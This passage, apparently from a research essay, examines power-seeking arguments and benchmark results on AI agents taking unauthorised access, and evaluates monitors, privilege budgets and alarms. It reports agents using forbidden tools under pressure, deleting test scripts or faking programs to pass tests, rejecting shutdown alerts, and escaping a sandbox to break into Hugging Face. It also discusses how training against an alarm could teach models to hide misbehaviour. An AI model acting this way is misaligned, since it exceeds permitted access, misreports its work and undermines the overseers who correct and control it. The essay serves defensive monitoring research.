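A permission graph shows what an agent could take, but not whether it will. The second premise is that agents tend to expand their options, including those that go on to do harm. This rests on a counting argument that an agent can achieve more goals from a position with more options. The argument is sound under its assumptions, but it gives limited reason to expect an agent to take access it doesn't need. In experiments with language models, the rate of overstepping has ranged from about 1% to nearly 50%. Much of that variation probably comes from whether the agent could finish its task by permitted means.

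### Instrumental convergence and POWER

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some of the same means are useful for very different goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, both expected an intelligent agent to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever it ultimately wants. In an Atari game, for instance, an agent has to keep its character alive whether it earns reward for finishing the game or for seeing something new.

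Critics replied that this reads human ambition into machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. They defined an agent's power in state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The reward function R represents a goal. V\* is the maximum total discounted reward an agent starting in s could collect under that goal, and E is the average over a distribution of goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is essentially attainable utility averaged over many goals.

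Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, it can choose the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With n such states, its POWER is n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

### Why most goals favour more options

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates its main result with a tiny version of Pac-Man. A ghost kills the player if it goes left, but if it goes right, it can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal gives these three endings the values 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders.

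| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Four of the six favour going right, simply because two of the three endings are on that side.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* generalises this with a theorem that compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where an outcome is the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. The theorem applies when swapping the labels of some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one, and no other outcome worth choosing shares states with either set. Then, of all the ways to shuffle a reward function's values among the states, at least as many make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. If shutdown is a single state that the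 agent can never leave, and the agent could settle in several other places, most shuffles make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible average reward over an unlimited future. The swap of labels also has to work exactly, and irregular randomness in the environment can prevent that. Finally, "most" gives every shuffle equal weight. I would worry most about this assumption when predicting a real agent's behaviour, because developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them.

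Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

The same count works for the coding agent in the running example. Suppose the agent will settle on one of its seven resources, and seven different values are assigned to them at random. The agent needs the first key to reach the most valuable resource in 4/7 of cases, and also needs the second key, to the production database, in 2/7. Most goals would therefore lead it to take the first key, but only a minority would lead it to take the second. The team's actual goal, a working build, may require neither key.

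Gaining POWER can also be a waste of time. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one direction has a POWER of 3/4 and another 2/3, but the second, which offers fewer endings, is optimal for two thirds of goals. A coding agent that can already repair the build would similarly waste time by collecting keys.

The theorem also applies most clearly when choosing one option closes off another. An agent that finds a key in a file rarely faces such a choice, because it can usually come back for the key later. The theorem therefore gives a stronger reason to expect an agent to resist losing a key it already has than to collect new ones early.

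Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER based on the best plan the agent knows. Their example has five endings, two of which each require finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the environment has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three endings, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. This version would rise when a coding agent learns a password, and a monitor's reading should rise then too.

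### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It applies to any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if shuffling the setting can turn every preference for the first set into a preference for the second. If n different shuffles do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

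An agent that picks an ending at random also meets the simplest form of the condition, and it survives two times out of three. The result therefore doesn't depend on the agent having anything like ambition. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that walks into the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent doesn't meet the condition.

That stubborn agent is a useful analogy for safety training. A developer might train a language model to accept thousands of different tasks but leave other people's credentials alone in all of them. The model would be retargetable in its tasks but not in its treatment of credentials, so the theorem would give no reason to expect it to take them. This restraint may be fragile, though, since Claude Code overstepped in the experiment by Qu and colleagues only when the prompt didn't spell out what was authorised.

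Turner and Tadepalli also warn against assuming that a trained agent tries to maximise its reward. Reward changes the network during training, but the network may not pursue reward in new situations. Turner has since come to consider optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to acquire resources first. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes the usual claim as saying that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals, and hence will pursue it. Gallow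 denies that agents will pursue power simply because it would be useful to them.

Gallow tests the second part directly by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asking whether it is more likely than chance to choose certain actions. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later, but finds no bias towards survival, resources or power in the ordinary sense. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

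This weakens the argument about catastrophe more than the case for option-set expansion as a warning signal, which depends on a bias towards having more choices later. But a bias doesn't guarantee that an agent will expand its options, and Gallow points out that having more options has drawbacks, such as the effort of deciding.

One reply is that a superintelligence will have to give up very little to acquire things. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so the reply assumes knowledge of its desires. The reply is more convincing for credentials, because reading a key often takes a single command, and the delay is small for nearly any task. But an agent that cares about staying within its instructions would still have a reason not to read a key they don't cover.

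Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that researchers are still investigating how strong convergence arguments are. They add that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying its rivals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts can support dangerous convergence.

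### SysAdmin: when the permitted route works

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven language models in charge of a Linux machine in an isolated test environment. Each run was one conversation containing ten tasks, such as configuring a login service or creating a user account, with up to 25 turns per task. The researchers chose tasks that an agent could finish without seeking power, but where extra power might seem helpful. They defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required.

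The experiment had four conditions: a baseline with no added pressure, a threat in the prompt to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a warning that someone would review its work for shortcuts, and both together. With ten runs per model in each condition, the experiment covered 2,800 tasks.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the records and flagged 51 tasks (1.82%). Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, leaving 40 (about 1.4%). The termination threat alone didn't increase the rate. The judge flagged 1.00% of tasks in that condition and 2.00% in the baseline, although these are only 7 and 14 cases.

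The table gives each model's corrected rate and its average score from the judge, from 0 to 1, for specification gaming. Specification gaming means passing the tests without doing what the task intended.

| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Specification gaming score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 |
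| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.005 |

As a positive control, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its scope and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can detect blatant cases, but it may still miss subtle ones. The reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 unflagged tasks. They agreed with the judge on every task in the sample and assumed the rest were also harmless.

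These rates don't measure option-set expansion directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate comes partly from starting tasks that nobody had assigned yet, apparently because it had seen their names in the queue. In one such case it installed two unnecessary programs, which gave it new tools. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes went back to repair earlier tasks to avoid termination, and this required no new access.

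The experiment could also have missed real expansion. Azarm and colleagues tuned the judge to ignore unneeded privilege escalation where it was standard practice, such as running a command with administrator rights. The agents also had root permissions and were told so, which left them little further control to gain on the machine.

The specification gaming results fit poorly with the second half of the premise. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a code server and then deleted the test script. GPT-5 mini failed to build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that gave the answers needed to pass the tests. Both agents misbehaved using access they already had, so a monitor that tracked only their access would probably have missed it.

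### PropensityBench: when the permitted route fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests what agents do when the safe way to complete a task doesn't work. Each of its 979 scenarios offers a safe tool and a forbidden one. The agent is told that both would achieve the objective and is warned about the harm the forbidden one would cause. The safe tool always returns an error that the agent can't fix. The tools are simulated, so no harm occurs.

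The agent then receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure. There are six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses and threats to the agent's existence, which makes 5,874 tasks in all. A model's score is the share of tasks in which it ever uses the forbidden tool.

Across 12 models, the average score was 18.6% without pressure messages and 46.9% by the highest level of pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final score, at 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0%. When asked, the models almost always said they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tools, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the results.

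The names of the forbidden tools also affected the scores. One such tool forced a privilege escalation to gain access to logs. When the researchers gave these tools harmless-sounding names but kept their functions and warnings the same, the average score rose to 64.2%, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

"Power-seeking" in *PropensityBench* is one of six kinds of pressure applied to the agent, not a behavior the benchmark measures. Messages offer the agent more influence, formal authority and access to restricted data if it completes the task. The average score under this pressure was 42.8%, the lowest of the six; the highest was 49.0%, under financial pressure. Offers of power, at least in this form, were therefore not especially effective on these models.

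The forbidden tool doesn't always expand the agent's options either. Some scenarios involve taking credentials or escalating privileges, but others involve damaging systems or developing dangerous chemicals. All 12 models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The experiment is better evidence that blocked tasks and pressure can make agents use tools they recognise as forbidden.

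### Three reasons for expansion

An agent might expand its options because its task requires it, because more options help with almost any goal, or because it is following instructions in text from an outsider. Each cause should produce a different pattern. If the coding agent takes a key because it can't fetch a file, giving it the file should stop the behaviour. If it takes keys because they are generally useful, it should do so on many unrelated tasks, even when nothing is blocking it. If it is following an instruction planted in the build logs, removing that instruction should stop the behaviour.

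*SysAdmin* comes closest to testing for a general tendency to expand options, because the permitted route was sufficient, and it found little expansion. *PropensityBench*, which tests what an agent will do to complete a blocked task, found a lot. Their percentages cannot be compared directly because the two differ in too many other ways, but together they suggest that obstacles are a more likely cause of expansion in these models than a general drive for power.

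Neither experiment tested planted instructions from an attacker, but in *SysAdmin* the researchers sometimes sent an agent a genuine security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Caution about outside text is a plausible explanation, since Claude called the alerts social engineering attempts and GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message, although the refusals also resemble the resistance to shutdown that the theory predicts. Azarm and colleagues scored them separately from power-seeking.

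Option-set expansion can be a useful warning signal even if agents have no general tendency to expand their options. An agent that starts without access to the production database has to gain access before it can do any damage there, whether it is seeking power, trying to repair a build or following an attacker's instruction. The signal's usefulness depends on whether expansion is more common before harm than during harmless work.

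If the theory held so widely that nearly every agent collected every key it could find, expansion would be just as common in harmless trajectories as in harmful ones, and a monitor couldn't use it to tell them apart. The signal is most useful if agents usually leave unnecessary access alone and the exceptions tend to be dangerous.

### Why a low average is not enough

A rate of 1.4% per task adds up when an agent does many tasks. If each task carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one case would be about 13% over ten tasks and 51% over fifty. The 40 confirmed cases in *SysAdmin* came from 280 runs of ten tasks each, so up to 14% of those runs contained at least one.

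The risk probably varies between attempts. Agents showed power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The association remained when Azarm and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, so long tasks that also tempt agents to seek power don't fully explain it. However, within individual models it was significant only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and Gemini's tendency to invent tasks may explain its result. The number of turns also reflects difficulty, so the result doesn't show that time alone makes agents seek power.

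Access also tends to last. If an agent takes a key during its third task and nobody revokes it, the agent still has it during the ninth, even if it never oversteps again. Azarm and colleagues note that their runs may have been too short for this kind of advantage to build up and suggest testing agents on work that lasts days or weeks.

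## Turning a measure of expansion into an alarm

Turning a measure of an agent's access into an alarm requires deciding which events to record, how to combine them into a number, and what value of that number should trigger a response. Statisticians solved much of the second of these problems decades ago, but there is little evidence on how well their methods work on agents' access. The closest tested systems are SafeMCP, a filter for agents' tools, and a monitor that OpenAI built for its own long-running agents. Both rely on judgements about where a trajectory is heading, and neither raises an alarm when access itself grows.

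### What to record

Four kinds of event matter: the agent is given access, finds a credential, takes it for later use, or uses it. These events leave traces in different places.

| Event | In the running example | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | The team issues the agent a token | Log of the system that issues credentials |
| Found | The agent opens the configuration file and the first key appears in the result | Trajectory |
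| Taken | The agent saves the key where its later commands can use it | Trajectory |
| Used | The agent opens the storage bucket with the key | Trajectory and the bucket's access log |

How much warning an alarm gives depends on which event triggers it. At PocketOS, logging only the credentials the agent used would have revealed nothing before the deletion, while logging the ones it found would have revealed the token earlier. But an alarm on found credentials will produce more false alarms, because an agent that prints a long file may never notice the key inside it.

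A language model also needs to do less than a person to take a key it has found. Once the key is in the model's context, the model can usually repeat it in a later command without saving it anywhere. A monitor that waits for the agent to save the key could therefore miss the whole event.

For each event, the monitor needs the time, the credential, the resources it opens and who authorised it, if anyone. Storing a fingerprint of each key is safer than storing the key itself, which would make the monitor's log another place to find credentials.

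### Four ways to read the record

The level is the number of resources the agent can use now, which is 7 at the end of the running example. It helps identify agents that start with too much access, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that picked up four resources in the last minute from one that had them all along.

A single-jump reading looks only at the latest step, so it can miss gradual growth. The largest jump in the example is 2.

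The gap compares the agent's access with what its task requires. The earlier count of unauthorised resources, which rose from 0 to 2 to 4, is a measure of this kind. The gap is closest to what the team cares about, but with a task like "fix the build", nobody knows at the start whether the fix will need the storage bucket.

The accumulated excess adds up growth beyond a normal allowance. The usual method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 and which factories use to notice when a process drifts. The rule is

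Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is the growth at step t, k is the allowance and the sum S starts at 0. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose an agent's access grows by 1.5 at every step, the allowance is 1 and the threshold is 4.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total growth | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
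| Accumulated excess | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The alarm comes at step 8. A rule that waits for a single jump of 5 never fires, however long the agent carries on. (JMP, a statistics program, uses a version that signals only when the sum exceeds the threshold, which here would mean step 9.)

A limit of 12 on total growth would also have triggered the alarm at step 8. The two rules differ when work steadily needs a little more access. If access grows by 1 a step, the total reaches 12 at step 12, while the accumulated excess stays at 0. The allowance therefore has to match how fast access grows in honest work. It also affects the delay, which is h divided by the growth above the allowance. Growth of 2 a step triggers the alarm after 4 steps, and growth of 1.1 a step triggers it after 40.

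A CUSUM falls during quiet steps, which suits a machine that drifts better than an agent that keeps the access it gains. If an agent gains 4 in one step, the sum rises to 3, and three quiet steps bring it back to 0, although the agent still has everything it gained. An operator would therefore want a limit on the level as well. The choice of weights matters at least as much as the choice of rule. The coding agent gains only 2 with each key, so on a plain count its sum could never get above 2. With the sensitivity weights used earlier for the permission graph, the first key adds 7, which raises the sum to 6 and sets off the alarm at once.

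Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, gives a standard case in which the threshold is 5 standard deviations, the allowance is half a standard deviation, and a process that hasn't changed produces a false alarm after 465 measurements on average. That figure assumes the measurements are independent and follow a bell curve around a fixed mean. An agent's access usually stays the same for many steps and then jumps, so an operator would have to set the threshold from records of honest trajectories.

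Researchers have started to use these methods on agents, though for purposes other than tracking access. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to how surprising an agent's behaviour is on several channels, to catch failing runs. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) scores a whole run on factors such as tool reliability and answer quality, and uses the scores to decide when the agent should stop or ask a person. The paper's tests used a working loop of retrieval and tools but no production traffic.

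### SafeMCP

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, treat an agent's power as the set of tools available to it in its current state. Their system runs on the server that supplies the tools, so it can withhold a tool before the agent ever considers using it. It sorts states into three kinds:

- **Safe:** no action can lead directly to a catastrophic failure.
- **Critical:** nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one action could lead to failure.
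- **Unsafe:** failure has already happened, or every available action leads to it.

When the coding agent reads the second key, for instance, it enters a critical state, because it can now delete the production database. SafeMCP wouldn't necessarily stop it there. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. The agent asks for its tools and receives a list without those that SafeMCP has filtered out.
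2. The agent chooses a tool and requests a call.
3. A language model inside SafeMCP predicts the state that would follow and labels it safe, critical or unsafe.
4. If the label is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the call and returns an error. Otherwise the call goes ahead.
5. The same model picks out the tools that could cause irreversible harm from the new state, and SafeMCP leaves them off the next list.

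In the researchers' example, an agent with an administrator's account disables a firewall to keep its access. When SafeMCP withholds the tool for disabling the firewall, the agent opens only the ports it needs.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for this job. They first trained it to predict next states and future dangers from recorded trajectories, then on 2,000 worked examples divided equally among the three kinds of state, and finally with rewards for correct labels and correct lists of tools. The first stage seems to matter, since safety in one test dropped from 0.98 to 0.80 without it.

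To test the system, they built PowerSeeking Bench, a set of 112 prompts. Each scenario has a chain of tool calls in which gaining power, for example by obtaining a credential, leads to a harmful final step. The agent's instructions put efficiency ahead of safety, and an obstacle such as a denied permission gives it a reason to seek more access. They also used ToolEmu, which has 144 tasks where an agent may cause harm by misunderstanding vague instructions. In the table, safety is roughly the share of cases without an unchecked risky action, and usefulness is the share in which the agent did what the test designers wanted.

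| Test | Agent | Safety, without and with SafeMCP | Usefulness, without and with SafeMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSeeking Bench | GPT-4o mini | 0.37, 0.92 | 0.17, 0.35 |
| PowerSeeking Bench | Gemini Flash | 0.57, 0.97 | 0.12, 0.29 |
| PowerSeeking Bench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50, 0.88 | 0.13, 0.19 |
| ToolEmu | GPT-4o | 0.42, 0.99 | 0.25, 0.22 |
| ToolEmu | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.42 |
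| ToolEmu | GPT-4o mini | 0.42, 0.98 | 0.17, 0.15 |
| ToolEmu | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33, 0.85 | 0.07, 0.07 |

Safety improved a lot everywhere. Usefulness rose on PowerSeeking Bench, probably in part because its scoring rules reward safe alternatives such as reporting the obstacle or asking a person for permission. Usefulness mostly fell on ToolEmu, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most useful agent, lost more than a fifth of its score.

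The third test, AgentHarm, has 176 harmful requests and 176 harmless ones. With GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP reduced the average score on harmful requests from 0.51 to 0.17 and on harmless ones from 0.79 to 0.76. Its over-blocking rate, the share of harmless requests that ended in a refusal, was 0.01. One competing filter refused 99% of the harmless requests. Another matched SafeMCP's rate of 0.01, but its score on harmful requests was 0.36, more than twice SafeMCP's. The over-blocking rate doesn't count cases where the agent kept going without a tool it needed, so the drop from 0.79 to 0.76 is a better measure of how much SafeMCP interfered with harmless tasks.

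The tests all used simulated tools, including 80 in PowerSeeking Bench, and the agents were mostly 2024 models. SafeMCP's training data also came from the simulated environments of ToolEmu and AgentHarm, although the tasks were different. SafeMCP still raised average safety from 31.2% to 77.6% on a benchmark from outside that training, so it hadn't merely learned those environments. These tests don't show whether it could keep up with a current agent on a real company's systems.

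The results are weaker evidence about option-set expansion than the benchmark's name suggests. By design, every chain in PowerSeeking Bench has the agent gain power before it does harm, so the benchmark can't show how often that happens in practice. SafeMCP also responds to predicted danger, regardless of how much the agent's access has grown. And filtering tools is of limited use with a coding agent whose only tool is "run this command", because the filter can only block all of the agent's work or none of it.

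### A budget for privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, the October 2026 proposal that agents should consider privilege when they plan, includes a detailed design for limiting it. An agent has a small baseline of access that doesn't draw on its budget. It can borrow more for a limited time, within an envelope that its owner sets in advance. The organisation also sets a ceiling, which lists combinations of access that no agent may hold. Each minute of borrowed access uses up a set amount of the agent's budget, which refills steadily.

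The basic cost is 1 for read access, 3 for write access and 9 for administrative access. The cost rises as the session approaches the ceiling, which in the worked example forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. The basic cost is multiplied by 1.5 once a session has touched one of these and by 3 once it has touched two, and the system refuses access to the third. Each one still counts after the access ends, because the agent may remember what it read. Frequent requests raise the cost further.

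Suppose the agent has to fix a build in a public repository and has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository opens an outside channel, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, writes for six and then gives up its access uses 93 units, including a small penalty for asking twice. If it had asked at the start for both kinds of access for 20 minutes, it would have used 240.

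This budget is a CUSUM rule that counts down to zero instead of up to a threshold. In the example, it holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the amount missing changes each minute by the units used minus 5, can't go below zero, and triggers a response at 600. Unlike the earlier rule, which added up growth, the budget adds up the access an agent holds, so a key that the agent keeps continues to use up units. When the budget runs out, the system takes back all the borrowed access without waiting for anyone to read an alert.

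The paper also describes an agent that obeys an instruction planted in a public comment and requests access to private repositories one after another. As it gains access to eight of them, the rate at which it uses its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The budget can't cover a ninth, so the owner receives a single question about the unusual requests, eight minutes after they began. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. The ceiling had blocked its attempts to publish anything. According to the paper, a disclosure can take seconds, so a budget limits exposure but doesn't guarantee that no harm occurs.

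These numbers come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to make the behaviour visible. Nobody has tested the design with real agents. According to the paper, the visible costs could fail because agents may ignore them or may economize so much that they don't finish their work.

### Monitors that follow the whole session

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes a system that watches for trends in a conversation by tracking how far it has moved from its original subject, how much sensitive information has built up, and whether the model is refusing less often. For agents, the paper suggests replacing the trend in refusals with trends in the privilege of the tools used, the number of data sources touched, the rate of sensitive reads and the share of actions that need elevated permissions. These measures are very close to option-set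 expansion, but the paper describes the agent version as a sketch and tests only the version for conversations.

Those tests still show that a detector can rank attacks above ordinary chats and yet miss most attacks if its alarm threshold comes from the wrong data. The researchers trained a detector on artificial conversations and tried it on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen chat about 92% of the time. But at the threshold carried over from the artificial data, the detector caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with false alarms on 1.8% of the chats. A threshold for access growth set on simulated tools could fail in the same way.

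Trends also take time to appear. Mishra and colleagues calculate the trend in refusals over six turns and note that the delay is at least that long. An agent that finds a key and deletes a database on the next step would finish before a trend was visible.

OpenAI has gone further and put a monitor into use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, able to work alone for very long periods, that took unwanted actions earlier tests hadn't revealed. The company paused access and built a monitor that looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor reads the whole trajectory as it develops, which is meant to catch harmful sequences of individually acceptable steps. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

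To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be low-severity. It published no counts and no false-positive rate, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did the first time. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt less. This is encouraging evidence from real work, but it isn't enough to estimate how reliable the alarm is.

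In one of the misses, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared. Without a good reason, it then began connecting to other machines belonging to its owner and tried unsuccessfully to connect to other employees' machines. It may not have gained any access, since the owner's account could probably already reach the owner's other machines. But a record of resources used for the first time would have shown the change immediately. This suggests adding simple counts to a monitor that relies on judgement, because judgement alone might accept a step that looks plausible.

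### Indicators, indications and warning levels

An alarm alerts an operator to one trajectory, but companies and governments also need to judge whether such events are becoming more common or more serious. For this, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate events such as missile launches.

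The method separates indicators, which are behaviours analysts decide in advance to watch for, from indications, which are documented evidence that those behaviours have happened. For example, "an agent acquires unauthorised permissions" is an indicator, and a trajectory in which the coding agent takes the second key without permission would be an indication. The most relevant of the report's seven indicators is unauthorised resource acquisition, which covers an agent gaining restricted interfaces, elevated permissions, help from people it recruits, and data to establish lasting capabilities. The others are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.

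The report then defines six warning levels:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that converge on one indicator |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
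| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

These levels are too coarse to stop an agent mid-task. They are meant to help people agree on a response before a crisis, and they don't define how much access an agent must gain before it counts as an incident. An access monitor could supply some of the evidence if somebody checks each alarm first. Otherwise, a badly set threshold could raise the warning level even if agents' behavior hasn't changed.

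Applying the levels also takes judgement. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed recent incidents at Level 2 and found that they converged on unauthorised resource acquisition. It identified three indicators in one incident, which meets one of the criteria for Level 4, but the incidents weren't widespread, and the scheme doesn't make clear how many criteria a level requires. The incidents are a good reason to watch for growth in access, but none had real-time monitoring, so they can't show whether an alarm would have worked.

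### What the logs miss

The log of issued credentials leaves out everything the agent finds for itself. If the coding agent worked under a privilege budget, reading the first key wouldn't count against that budget, because the system never issued the key to the agent. The guarantees in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* require every route by which an agent can act to pass through the issuer, which the paper calls its most demanding assumption. That assumption can fail because tools may hold their own credentials, and servers may keep tokens that the issuer no longer lists as active.

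The trajectory shows the keys an agent finds, but it also has gaps. If an administrator gives the agent's account a new role, nothing in the trajectory changes until the agent tries to use the role. The trajectory also leaves out jobs that keep running after the session, like the nightly job discussed earlier. An agent may write a key into its notes and read it back the next day, so a monitor that starts every session from zero would treat old access as new or miss it.

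Comparing the logs can expose some of these gaps. When a resource's access log shows the agent using a credential, an earlier record should show somebody granting it or the agent finding it. If no such record exists, the monitor has missed a route. By then the agent has used the credential, but the operator can add the route before the next task.

Neither log shows what the agent has noticed. Its written reasoning may help, for instance if the agent writes that a key looks powerful, but it could also notice the key without mentioning it. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes monitoring changes in agents' written reasoning, treats that text only as a proxy for the hidden reasoning. A large and lasting shift in the text is a reason to investigate, but the absence of one doesn't show that the hidden reasoning is sound or unchanged.

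### Training against the alarm

A company with a working alarm will be tempted to use it in training, penalising the model whenever the alarm goes off in the hope that the agent learns to avoid unnecessary access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests a study of this kind, with a reward that penalises privilege, to test whether a preference for less access carries over to unfamiliar tools.

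But the penalty applies only to the access the monitor records, which is never all of the agent's access. Suppose agents expand their access without good reason in 100 of 10,000 trajectories, and the monitor detects 90 of them. Training then eliminates 81 of the detected cases and none of the others. Alarms fall by 90%, from 90 to 9, while actual cases fall from 100 to 19. That is a large improvement, but the monitor now misses 10 of 19 cases instead of 10 of 100, so the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

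It would be worse if training moved cases from the detected group to the undetected one. The agent wouldn't need to intend this, because training favours whatever behaviour avoids the penalty. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers deliberately trained models to deceive. Safety training then sometimes taught those models to recognise tests and hide their unsafe behaviour better. Because the deception was planted, the experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it would happen to an ordinary coding agent.

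One precaution is to keep some measures out of training. If the company penalises the accumulated excess during training, it can still compare credentials found with credentials used, and have people review a random sample of trajectories that set off no alarm. If alarms fall but the share of trajectories with problems in that sample doesn't, the training has probably damaged the signal.

A company can also train a model to correct the cause of a problem. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, trained them to remember better, and reports that the new model stayed aligned for longer. An agent that still remembers late in a run which systems it may use has less reason to set off the alarm, and its training never rewarded it for avoiding the alarm.

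## Whether expansion comes before harm in recorded cases

The third premise is that an agent gains access long enough before it does harm for a warning to be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had regained a route to the internet about three days before they took anything, and OpenAI staff had seen signs of earlier gains in access in May and June. In other cases, the gap was only seconds, or the agent needed no new access.

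### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use software flaws. It had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents shared one service, a package server that supplied them with software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents used this server to post messages to each other and to reach the internet. Dates in the table are in UTC.

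| Date | What agents gained | What OpenAI staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | A place to leave notes for other agents | No response reported |
| 26 May | Internet access through the package server | A team saw use of the message board and disallowed internet access at about this time |
| 26 June | Administrator access to the server | No response reported |
| 27 June | | An alert about network scanning; staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
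| 5–6 July | | After an outage, staff found the administrator access, revoked credentials and rebuilt the server |
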